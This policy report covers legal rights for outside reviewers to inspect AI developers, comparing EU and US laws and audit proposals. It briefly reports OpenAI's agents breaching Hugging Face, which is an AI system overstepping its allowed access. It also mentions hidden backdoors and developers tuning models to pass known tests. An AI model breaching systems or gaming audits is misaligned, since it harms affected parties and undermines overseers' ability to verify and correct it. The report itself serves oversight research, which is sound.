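# A legal right of access for outside AI reviewers: whom it should bind, what reviewers may see and publish, and how it differs from approval of releases

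## What outside reviewers can see of an AI developer, and what a legal right would add

A right of access for outside AI reviewers is a legal right to inspect an AI developer's models, records and practices, with access that the developer cannot refuse or withdraw at will. Outside reviewers are people or organisations independent of the developer who examine its models or how it works. They include evaluators, who test what a model can do, and auditors, who check a company's claims and conduct against a standard. In its fullest form, the law would require certain developers to admit these reviewers, give them an employee's level of access, and let them publish what they find. No known statute combines all of these elements. Some exist in enacted law, and others only in bills, company promises or proposals.

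Most outside assessment of AI today relies on public information and public products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for audits of the most capable developers. When a company does share non-public material, it usually does so under an individually negotiated contract whose terms the public rarely sees. In March 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on information policy, reported in *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* that respondents to its consultation called the lack of access one of the chief barriers to holding AI companies to account.

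### Weights, hosted services and models kept inside

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that it uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone with the weights, the code to run them and enough hardware can operate the model without the company that built it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples, and notes that "open source" is usually the wrong name for such releases because most leave out the training data and training code. A developer cannot recall weights after publishing them.

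Other models stay on the company's own computers, and customers reach them through an application or an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes such a closed model as a hidden procedure that takes in text and returns text. The procedure may include more than one model, with filters before and after, so a customer who gets a refusal cannot tell which part produced it.

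A developer may also keep a model for its own staff without releasing it, which is called internal deployment. Outsiders then have neither a file to download nor an account through which to use the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer, expects companies to use the most advanced future systems internally first. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that release generates signals regulators can observe and internal use does not, so regulators cannot reliably work out on their own which internal systems exist or what they can do.

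These terms describe models, and one company can have models of every sort. OpenAI sells access to GPT-5 through its API, and in August 2025 it also published the weights of two other models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. A reviewer who downloads those two learns little about GPT-5.

### What there is to inspect

Brundage and colleagues compiled one of the fuller lists of what a company could show an auditor, from the model itself to board minutes and casual conversations with employees. The table condenses that list and shows what published weights reveal about each item.

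| Item | What it includes | Do published weights reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | Answers to test questions, with and without safeguards | Yes, for the published model. The developer's hosted product may add filters and instructions that the download lacks. |
| Weights and internal workings | The parameters, the intermediate numbers in each computation, behaviour after further training | Yes |
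| Training records | Data, code, earlier saved versions, logs of computing power | No, unless the developer publishes them separately |
| Safety tests | Results, methods, scoring rules and transcripts of the developer's own tests | No. Outsiders can run new tests but cannot see which ones the developer ran. |
| Monitoring | Dashboards, system logs, detection of misuse | No |
| Internal use | Unreleased models and the permissions they have inside the company | No |
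| Incident records | Internal reports, escalation messages, user complaints | No |
| Decisions | Board minutes, approvals, internal risk assessments | No |
| Staff | Interviews, attendance at meetings, step-by-step demonstrations of a process | No |

The access described in the first two rows is valuable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers who have a model's weights can check the developer's claims against the model's behaviour and attack it with the same tools an adversary would use. It also acknowledges that weights alone do not let anyone reproduce the training. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) calls open weights "only the finished artifact" because the choices about data and the later rounds of training that shaped the model's behaviour stay with the developer.

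A company that publishes its models' weights may still disclose little else. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their flagship models, the resources behind them and their effects. The average was about 41. According to Stanford's summary of the index, the five open-weight developers as a group did better than the eight closed ones in every broad area, but IBM and AI21 Labs, with an average of 81, account for the overall lead. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are among the most influential, averaged 30. The index counts only public disclosure, so a low score means that outsiders have little to judge a company by and does not show that its practices are bad.

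Monitoring is unusual because publishing a model's weights can reduce it. A developer that hosts its model can log how customers use it. Tse and colleagues write that once the weights are public, the developer can no longer observe what people do with them, and nobody holds a central record that a reviewer could request. The developer still has records of any service it hosts and of what its own staff do with newer models.

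Incident records matter because companies do not always volunteer them. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, cites two cases from 2026. OpenAI did not report a May incident at RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language, and it has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about what the law requires. Reviewers could not have discovered either event by studying a downloaded model.

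### Black-box and white-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box from white-box access and describes levels in between. With black-box access, a reviewer can only put questions to the model and read its answers. White-box access also lets the reviewer examine the model's weights, its activations (the numbers each layer of the network passes to the next) and its gradients (which measure how the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly). It allows fine-tuning too, which means training the model a little further to see what it can then do.

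They argue against relying on questions and answers partly because the number of possible inputs is so large that testers have to guess which ones matter. Such tests have missed backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular input sets off. A tester who can only question the system also cannot study the filters separately from the model. And a developer that knows the test questions could adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the flaw. Fine-tuning, by contrast, can bring out harmful abilities that the model does not display in ordinary use.

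*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box testing as the minimum access necessary for an audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system and works whatever the system's design. The paper also observes that each stronger form of access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, which is roughly what developers fear. Casper and colleagues propose addressing part of this worry by letting reviewers run any analysis on the model without being able to copy its weights.

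The value of seeing a model's internals seems to depend on the task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access, the number of questions they could ask and their size. More questions and a larger auditor helped more than access to internals in estimating whether 1,650 simple classifiers treated two groups differently. Access was decisive in catching a developer that passes off the response to one input as the response to another. In detecting lies by four large language models, the first level of access to the hidden layers made the crucial difference, but more access did not always help with kinds of lie that the auditor had not seen in training. Two of the three experiments used toy models, and a better method might get more from the same access, so the results do not establish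 what a real audit needs, but they are a reason not to assume that deeper access is always better.

White-box access covers only the model. Casper and colleagues use a separate term, outside-the-box access, for documentation, training data, source code, deployment details and the findings of internal tests, none of which white-box access includes by itself. Publishing the weights therefore gives everyone something close to white-box access without opening the rest of the company to review. Outside evaluators' access is also short, usually days rather than weeks, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026); two evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

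### Permission, safe harbour and right

Nearly all of the deeper access that reviewers have had so far has depended on developers' permission. Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic let the US Commerce Department test their models before release. *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*, in The Next Web, describes this arrangement as voluntary and without legal basis. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the one outside investigation that followed also depended on permission. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate seven questions agreed in advance, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could strike any non-public information from their report.

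A willing company can give reviewers more access than a legislature would ever require. But it can also withdraw that access, so reviewers who hope to return have a reason to be careful not to offend it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing power, funding or model access behind them never reached more than partial independence. Twelve is a small sample, and those projects are very different from an inspection of a large developer's offices, but reviewers who rely on a company's permission have the same kind of dependence.

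A safe harbour is legal protection from lawsuits or account bans for researchers who test a system in good faith. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asked companies for two voluntary commitments, one against legal action and one against closing researchers' accounts, and said that the company should not be the sole judge of good faith. A legislature could make these protections law, but they would still cover only testing that researchers can already do. They would not give anyone an account on an unreleased model or a copy of an incident log.

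A right of access obliges the developer to give reviewers access. If the developer refuses, the reviewer can turn to a court or a regulator, and the developer has to justify the refusal. How much the right helps reviewers depends on its wording. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify what that means in practice. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), an Illinois law of July 2026, SB 315, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from 2028. This requirement comes close to a right of access only if auditors can insist on seeing what they need for the audit.

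### What a drafter has to settle

A law's scope trigger is the condition that decides whom it binds. A release-based trigger applies when a developer publishes a model or offers it to others. It covers a small laboratory that posts its weights online but may leave out a large company that keeps its best model for its own staff. *AI Behind Closed Doors* examined more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public release. However, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) considers it an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment at all. The alternative is a trigger based on the developer's scale and opacity. Scale can be measured by training compute, capability, revenue, spending or users. Opacity is the extent to which outsiders cannot inspect the developer's models, training, internal use and incidents.

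The drafter must also decide what reviewers may see and what they may publish. The most demanding proposals would give reviewers employee-level access, meaning the same access as the developer's own staff who do comparable risk work. Some would give it to embedded evaluators, who work inside the company over a long period. A right to publish would let reviewers release their findings without the developer's approval, after specified sensitive material is redacted. If reviewers had full access but no right to publish, the public would learn only what the developer allowed them to release.

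A transparency duty requires a developer to disclose information or permit inspection, but the developer still decides whether to release a model, even if the findings are bad. Under an approval gate, a developer may not train, use or release a model until an authority or licensed body allows it.

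## 2022 to 2025: review by permission, and the first legal right of access, for online platforms

Between 2022 and 2025, AI developers decided who could review their models and on what conditions. During the same years, the European Union brought in the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and search engines that is separate from its AI Act. Article 40 gives outside researchers a right of access to data held by the largest services, which cannot refuse it at will. The act entered into force two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its drafters did not have chatbots in mind. But the right depends on a service's size, and in August 2026 the European Commission brought ChatGPT under it.

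### Reviews on the developers' terms

Anyone with an account could put questions to a commercial model, but they had to accept the company's terms of service. In March 2024, 23 researchers reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney prohibited much of what safety testers do, such as jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards). The companies wrote these terms to deter abuse but didn't make clear when research was exempt. They could sue a researcher, or close the researcher's account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal.

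The group knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. It withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous. In the one case it describes, an artist found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning. The suspensions cost hundreds of dollars in lost fees. Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open a new account.

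The alternative was to wait for an invitation from a company. Some companies picked outsiders to test a model before release, and some ran programmes that gave chosen researchers deeper access. Contracts for this access could require confidentiality. Unsuccessful applicants to the programmes often got no reply, and researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped.

These conditions affected what researchers studied. Much of the work concentrated on Meta's Llama 2, which researchers could run on their own machines without risking the loss of an account, and on OpenAI's models, which had many users and often lax enforcement. The group also worried that researchers would test milder attacks instead of dangerous ones, or share serious findings only with close contacts.

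The group compared policies for one system from each of seven developers: OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude 2, Inflection-1, Meta's Llama 2, Midjourney v6 and Cohere's Command. It recorded what access each company offered, how the company enforced its usage policy, and whether it had a safe harbour or paid outsiders for reporting security flaws. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement. The group found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. The existing safe harbours mostly covered conventional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts, and left out jailbreaks and hateful output. Meta and Anthropic kept "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the paper, but the group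 still found the wording ambiguous.

The comparison relied on company documents and is the firmer part of the evidence. The account of researchers' reactions came from informal conversations among the group and its colleagues. The group acknowledged that this sample missed people whom the risks had deterred altogether, so the conversations cannot be used to estimate how common the problem was.

An open letter accompanying the paper asked the companies to make the paper's two commitments. The legal commitment covered good-faith research that followed the company's rules for reporting flaws. In the United States, a company might otherwise sue researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under the part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids bypassing technical locks. The group pointed out that OpenAI, in defending a copyright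 suit by the *New York Times*, had already alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

To meet the technical commitment, a company could let universities or non-profit bodies authorise researchers' accounts, or offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. In return, researchers would test only the permitted systems, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

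One objection is that people with bad intentions would call themselves researchers. The group answered that each person's conduct would be judged afterwards, and anyone who had broken the rules would lose protection. This works well for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for account suspensions, because a company that sees someone extracting dangerous instructions has to decide at once whether to cut them off. The group conceded that telling researchers from abusers was the main difficulty with the technical commitment, but considered it solvable.

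A company can also waive only its own legal claims. Producing certain images is a crime in some countries whatever the purpose, and the group looked to governments to address that. It cited a 2022 US Department of Justice policy that good-faith security research should not lead to charges.

### The case against relying on questions and answers

A researcher with a fully protected account would still have only black-box access. In January 2024, Casper and colleagues wrote that, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of proprietary models had received little more than that, sometimes with limited documentation such as a model card (a developer's summary of a model).

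Meanwhile, governments were including audits in their plans for AI, often without specifying what auditors should be able to see. Companies had an interest in limiting access. In 2021, Google lobbied the EU over its draft AI Act, claiming that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called the claim unsubstantiated.

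Casper and colleagues also argued that black-box tests can mislead, because a system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. An auditor with white-box access can use gradients to calculate which change to an input will push the model towards a failure. This finds failures faster than guessing, and a model that withstands it has passed a harder test. Training data and records of how the model was developed let an auditor trace a fault to the decision that caused it. They concluded that audit reports should state what access the auditors had, and that audits meant to give more assurance need more access.

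*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues for black-box access as the minimum and adds that black-box tests are easy to repeat. It does not settle when an auditor needs more access, so it is compatible with the position of Casper and colleagues. To protect developers' secrets during deeper audits, they proposed controlled interfaces, secure rooms and legal duties like those of auditors in other industries.

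Both descriptions of practice are out of date. Newer models have replaced all seven systems in the safe-harbour comparison, and a company's policies from early 2024 don't show what it allows today. Some outside reviewers have gone well beyond questions and answers, as in the investigation at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face breach, but they still needed the developer's permission.

### Article 40, step by step

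Under Article 33 of the Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, the strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must designate each service. It can use the company's own figures or other information, so a company cannot avoid designation by declining to report its numbers. The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. The Commission must end the designation if the service stays below the threshold for a full year.

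Researchers who want data that is not public go through a regulator. Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, and the one that matters most is in the country where the company has its EU base. Paragraphs 4 to 10 of Article 40 set out the procedure:

1. **Application.** The researchers apply to that coordinator. They may also apply to the coordinator in their own country, which makes an initial assessment and passes the file on.
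2. **Vetting.** The coordinator checks that the researchers belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. They must also show that they need the data they ask for, and that the request is proportionate to the project.
3. **Request.** If the researchers meet the conditions, the coordinator grants them the status of "vetted researchers" for that project and sends the company a reasoned request with a deadline.
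4. **Objection.** The company has 15 days to ask for a change. It may do so on only two grounds: that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must propose another way to meet the purpose of the request.
5. **Decision.** The coordinator rules on the objection within another 15 days.
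6. **Access.** The company supplies the data through a suitable interface, such as an online database or an API.
7. **Publication.** The researchers must already have committed to publishing their results free of charge within a reasonable time after finishing.

The company has no say in who the researchers are and cannot object that their project is likely to embarrass it. Only the coordinator can end their access, after finding that the researchers no longer meet the conditions and hearing their response.

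However, the research must help to detect and understand "systemic risks" in the EU, or to assess what the company does about them. Article 34 lists these risks as illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, civic debate or public security; and harm to public health, children or people's well-being.

Article 40 does not let the company approve results before publication. Researchers must commit to publishing their results, subject to the rights of the service's users and data protection law, and they remain bound by the confidentiality conditions they accepted for the data. But Article 40 does not expressly protect them from a lawsuit over what they publish.

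Paragraph 12 covers data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts. Researchers may need it in bulk, which the ordinary website does not provide. They do not have to belong to a research organisation, but most of the other conditions apply. They apply directly to the company, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish coordinator. Having companies handle these applications themselves led to the first major enforcement case.

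The act gives other outsiders different access. Regulators can demand data to check compliance. They can also require a company to explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them. In the wording reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, this power covers search engines as well as platforms. Under Article 37, each designated service must pay for an independent audit at least once a year, and the auditors are entitled to all relevant data, entry to the premises and answers to their questions.

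### How the right has worked

The vetted route came fully into effect only in October 2025, almost three years after the act entered into force. Article 40 left the technical conditions to a later regulation, which the Commission adopted at the start of July 2025. That regulation defines how companies must share data with vetted researchers, and what companies and national authorities must publish to help researchers make requests (Van de Kerkhof, *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*, 2025). Researchers now apply through a central online portal (Coimisiún na Meán, *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions*, 2025).

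In December 2025, *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* reported that legal, technical and organisational barriers still hindered research. At least one project under way concerns AI. According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to investigate whether the AI summaries in Google's search results take readers away from news sites. About a year of experience is too little to tell whether regulators will vet quickly or how they will treat claims of trade secrecy.

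There is more evidence on access to public data. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the act. Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* lists three breaches: misleading paid checkmarks, an inadequate archive of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers. X's terms barred scraping (the automated collection of public posts), and its application procedure added hurdles.

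The reasoning became public in January 2026, when the Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives published the decision and presented it as proof of European censorship. In *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, Marsh and Seiling (2026) reject the committee's claim that the EU sought X's internal data. The access in question matched a package that X sold to anyone for $5,000 or more a month.

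According to *Digital Services Act*, an analysis on the German site netzpolitik.org, X had approved only about 5% of researchers' requests. It had turned down applicants who could not prove beyond doubt that they would use the data solely to study systemic risks. The Commission rejected that standard. It also ruled that taking more than two months over an application is undue delay, and that X could not make access depend on payment, institutional affiliation or a location in the EU. Researchers who meet the legal conditions may scrape public data without asking first.

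The decision also shows how a regulator can stop a company from using a subsidiary to avoid responsibility. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) explains that the Commission addressed the decision to X's Irish company, to two parent companies including X.AI Holdings, and to Musk personally. The Commission treated them as one economic unit, as the EU's courts do in competition cases. AI developers also divide their business among several legal entities, so a law giving reviewers access to AI systems would need a similar rule.

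X's first proposed remedies were inadequate, and the Commission accepted a revised set on 15 July 2026. X promised to stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping, to process applications faster and to provide free access through its API. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, doubts that the promises will last, partly because the Commission has disclosed little about how the new vetting will work. He cites a tracker to which researchers submit their correspondence with platforms. None of the tracked applications to X had led to direct access. Researchers choose whether to contribute, so the tracker may over-represent those who failed to get access.

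The Board for Digital Services, which helps coordinate oversight of the act, had also found the overall plan insufficient, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. The Commission responded by clarifying several points that X must take into account. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit, so proof of compliance will probably not arrive before 2027, although the duty to share public data took effect in 2023.

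### ChatGPT comes under the act

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first time it had designated an AI chatbot. OpenAI had reported an average of about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU over the six months to March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. That is more than three times the threshold. OpenAI must comply with the additional duties by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Until then, researchers cannot use Article 40 to demand data from OpenAI.

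Neither the Commission nor a court has yet settled how much of ChatGPT the right of access covers. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web to answer a query. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that many conversations with ChatGPT involve no search, and that the user count covers only the search function. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would then have to assess. They also argue that the design of the underlying model affects the information people receive. If that argument is accepted, researchers could ask about matters such as training data. OpenAI could reasonably reply that a law on search engines does not cover everything its models do.

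### What an AI law could take from Article 40

The regulator's role would be the easiest part to carry over to an AI statute. The statute could have a public body choose the reviewers, limit the developer to a short list of grounds for objecting, and require it to offer a substitute whenever it objects. X's record shows the risk of letting a company process the applications itself, but the vetted route is still too new to show that a regulator does it better.

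Objections based on confidentiality would cause more trouble. A social network can often share data about posts without revealing much about its business. An AI developer might object to almost every serious request, arguing that its weights, training methods and safeguards are trade secrets and that details of the safeguards would help attackers. A regulator would then need enough technical skill to judge, within about two weeks, whether a proposed substitute would let the reviewers do their work. Casper and colleagues suggest secure rooms and controlled interfaces, which are plausible substitutes.

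Article 40's threshold would have to change to cover AI developers, because it counts the users of a service that is already available. A model that a developer keeps for its own staff has no public users, however capable it is. A developer could also do most of its business with a few large customers and never reach 45 million users. A law meant to cover such companies would need to use another measure, such as computing power or spending. It would also need a different list of risks, because Article 34 does not mention models that help to build weapons or act against their developer's instructions. "Public security" might cover some of these cases, but researchers would have to argue that it does.

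A larger difference is that Article 40 gives researchers data for an approved project but does not let them work inside the company. They must say in advance what data they need and why. Someone studying public posts can do this, but an outsider studying an AI developer may not know which logs it keeps or which internal tests it has run. The article also does not entitle researchers to interview staff, attend meetings or experiment on an unreleased model.

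Auditors under Article 37 have access to a company's premises and a right to ask questions, so they are closer to what supporters of embedded evaluators want. But the company pays them, and their task is to check whether it complies with the act. The company may also remove confidential information from the published report if it gives regulators the full text and its reasons for the removals.

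## 2024 to 2026: laws on release, disclosure and audits

Most of the laws that American states and the EU wrote specifically for AI developers require a company to publish documents about its own safety work. Only the Illinois law also requires it to hire an auditor. None of these laws copied Article 40. They differ on what the developer must disclose, what an outsider may see, and who reads the result, and these details determine whether any of them amounts to a right of access.

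### SB 1047 and the veto of 2024

California's SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, passed the legislature in August 2024. It covered the most expensive models, defined by the computing power and money used to train them.

Before training such a model, the developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety and security protocol, and have a way to shut the model down completely. It had to publish the protocol with redactions, and the state's attorney general could read the full text. The bill also barred a developer from making a model available, or using it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included a chemical attack with mass casualties and a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. The developer judged the risk itself and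 did not need an official's approval before release, but the attorney general could sue afterwards.

From 2026 the developer would also have needed a yearly audit by an independent third party. The bill entitled the auditor to any unredacted materials the audit required, and required the auditor to report on the developer's compliance and internal controls. The developer would then have published a redacted copy of the report, and the attorney general could have asked for the unredacted version. "Materials" most naturally means documents. The bill did not mention interviews with staff or experiments on an unreleased model, although the state agency responsible for the detailed audit rules might have added them.

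The opponents included Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng. Much of their case concerned open-weight models. A developer cannot switch off copies of published weights on other people's computers or stop a stranger from training the safeguards out of them. The opponents argued that few companies would risk publishing weights if the law held them responsible for what strangers did with modified copies. Wiener's amendments partly addressed these objections. The final text limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and made a company that spent more than $10 million on modifying a model responsible for the result. The original developer remained responsible for cheaper modifications, so the opponents were not satisfied.

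This is a serious objection to the shutdown duty and the limit on release, but a weak one to the audit, because an auditor can read a developer's test records whether or not the developer publishes its weights. The bill combined the audit with the other provisions, so the veto ended them all.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models did as much harm. He also objected that it did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, highlights his demand that rules rest on "empirical evidence and science" and his complaint that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions". These are reasons to change whom the law covers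 and what standard it sets, and none is specific to outside inspection. Newsom agreed in the same message that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics, including Li, for advice on regulating the most capable models. The California Governor's Office (2025) released their final report in June 2025, after the public had commented on a March draft. The group favoured more disclosure, outside verification and a safe harbour for researchers.

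Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, that September. The California Governor's Office (2026) describes it as the first law of its kind in any US state and says other states have since modelled laws on it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a transparency report summarising their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. SB 53 has no equivalent of the earlier rule against releasing a model at unreasonable risk.

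SB 53 does not give outside reviewers a right of access. A company's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess risk, and its transparency report must state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company that gave an evaluator two days of access could comply by disclosing that. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that clause before the final vote. The public can read the frameworks and transparency reports, though companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. The incident reports and the summaries on internal use go to state officials and are exempt from requests under California's public-records law.

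New York's RAISE Act ended up close to SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the condition that legislators amend it, and the amended law uses much of SB 53's language and omits the prohibition. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees developers, who must report serious incidents within 72 hours. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and does not require audits.

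These laws still give reviewers something to check. Once a company publishes a framework it must follow, a journalist, former employee or tester can compare its conduct with its promises. But most of what a framework promises happens inside the company, where outsiders cannot check it.

### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the act presumes based on the computing power used in training. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. It must also keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Most of this information goes to regulators rather than the public.

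Article 92 comes closer to inspection than anything in the two state laws. If the documents are not enough for the Commission to judge whether a developer complies, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it may evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. Article 93 lets it require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

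The right belongs to the Commission, however. Outside experts get access only if the Commission appoints them to study a question it has chosen, and Article 92 does not entitle them to publish anything. An evaluator who suspects a problem can report it to the Commission but cannot compel an investigation.

The Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the act, offers independent evaluators more than the act does. Signatories agree to have qualified outsiders test a model before release, unless the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they searched early and found nobody suitable. After release, they agree to give outside evaluators free access, including to the versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to sue these evaluators for their testing or for publishing the findings, as long as the evaluators meet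 certain conditions, such as following the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure may not normally delay publication by more than 30 business days.

Of the texts discussed in this section, the Code comes closest to a right to publish. But a company can decline to sign it, as Meta did, and its promise covers only findings from testing the model, so someone who learned about an incident from internal records would not clearly benefit. The Code also does not define how deep "appropriate" access should be, as Charnock and colleagues observed.

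### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, keeps the framework, the transparency reports and the incident reports. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the framework as covering risks from internal use as well as release. The act adds a third-party audit, which DLA Piper (2026) says no other AI law in the United States requires. Cooley (2026) sees the audit requirement as part of a wider change, from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to demonstrate that their processes work, and compares it with the audits under the EU's Digital Services Act.

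The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor examines each year whether the developer complies with the act and whether its internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices.

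Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes who may carry out the audit. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment may not depend on the result.

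The Illinois act requires the developer to give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. The auditor must accept the developer's security protocols and confidentiality requirements. Carahsoft, a technology supplier that has summarised the act for public-sector customers, notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce it and that it creates no private right of action. An auditor whom a developer turned away therefore could not sue under the act. The auditor's options would probably be to record the refusal in the report, tell the attorney general if the confidentiality terms allow it, or resign. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

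The report states whether the developer has "substantially complied", according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send them to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. Yet DLA Piper found no provision that gives the agency or any other state body an explicit right to read the full report. The attorney general may be able to obtain it in an ordinary investigation, but would first need a reason to open one, which the redacted copy may not provide. On this point the Illinois act is weaker than SB 1047, which let the attorney general ask for the unredacted report.

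Legislators and industry argued over the audit while the bill was in committee. According to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing in the May draft to stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor. Sponsors then added rules on who qualifies as an auditor, what the audit includes and how to protect proprietary information. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, still objected that the law would make private firms decide highly subjective questions. Another critic complained that Illinois was abandoning an understanding that three states would follow the same framework in the first year of such laws.

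TechNet's objection is partly right. An auditor can check whether a company held the meeting its framework promised, but judging whether its internal controls are adequate requires a standard, and auditors have no long record of applying one to AI developers. No audit under the Illinois act has taken place, so nobody yet knows how auditors will judge adequacy.

### The FRONTIER Act

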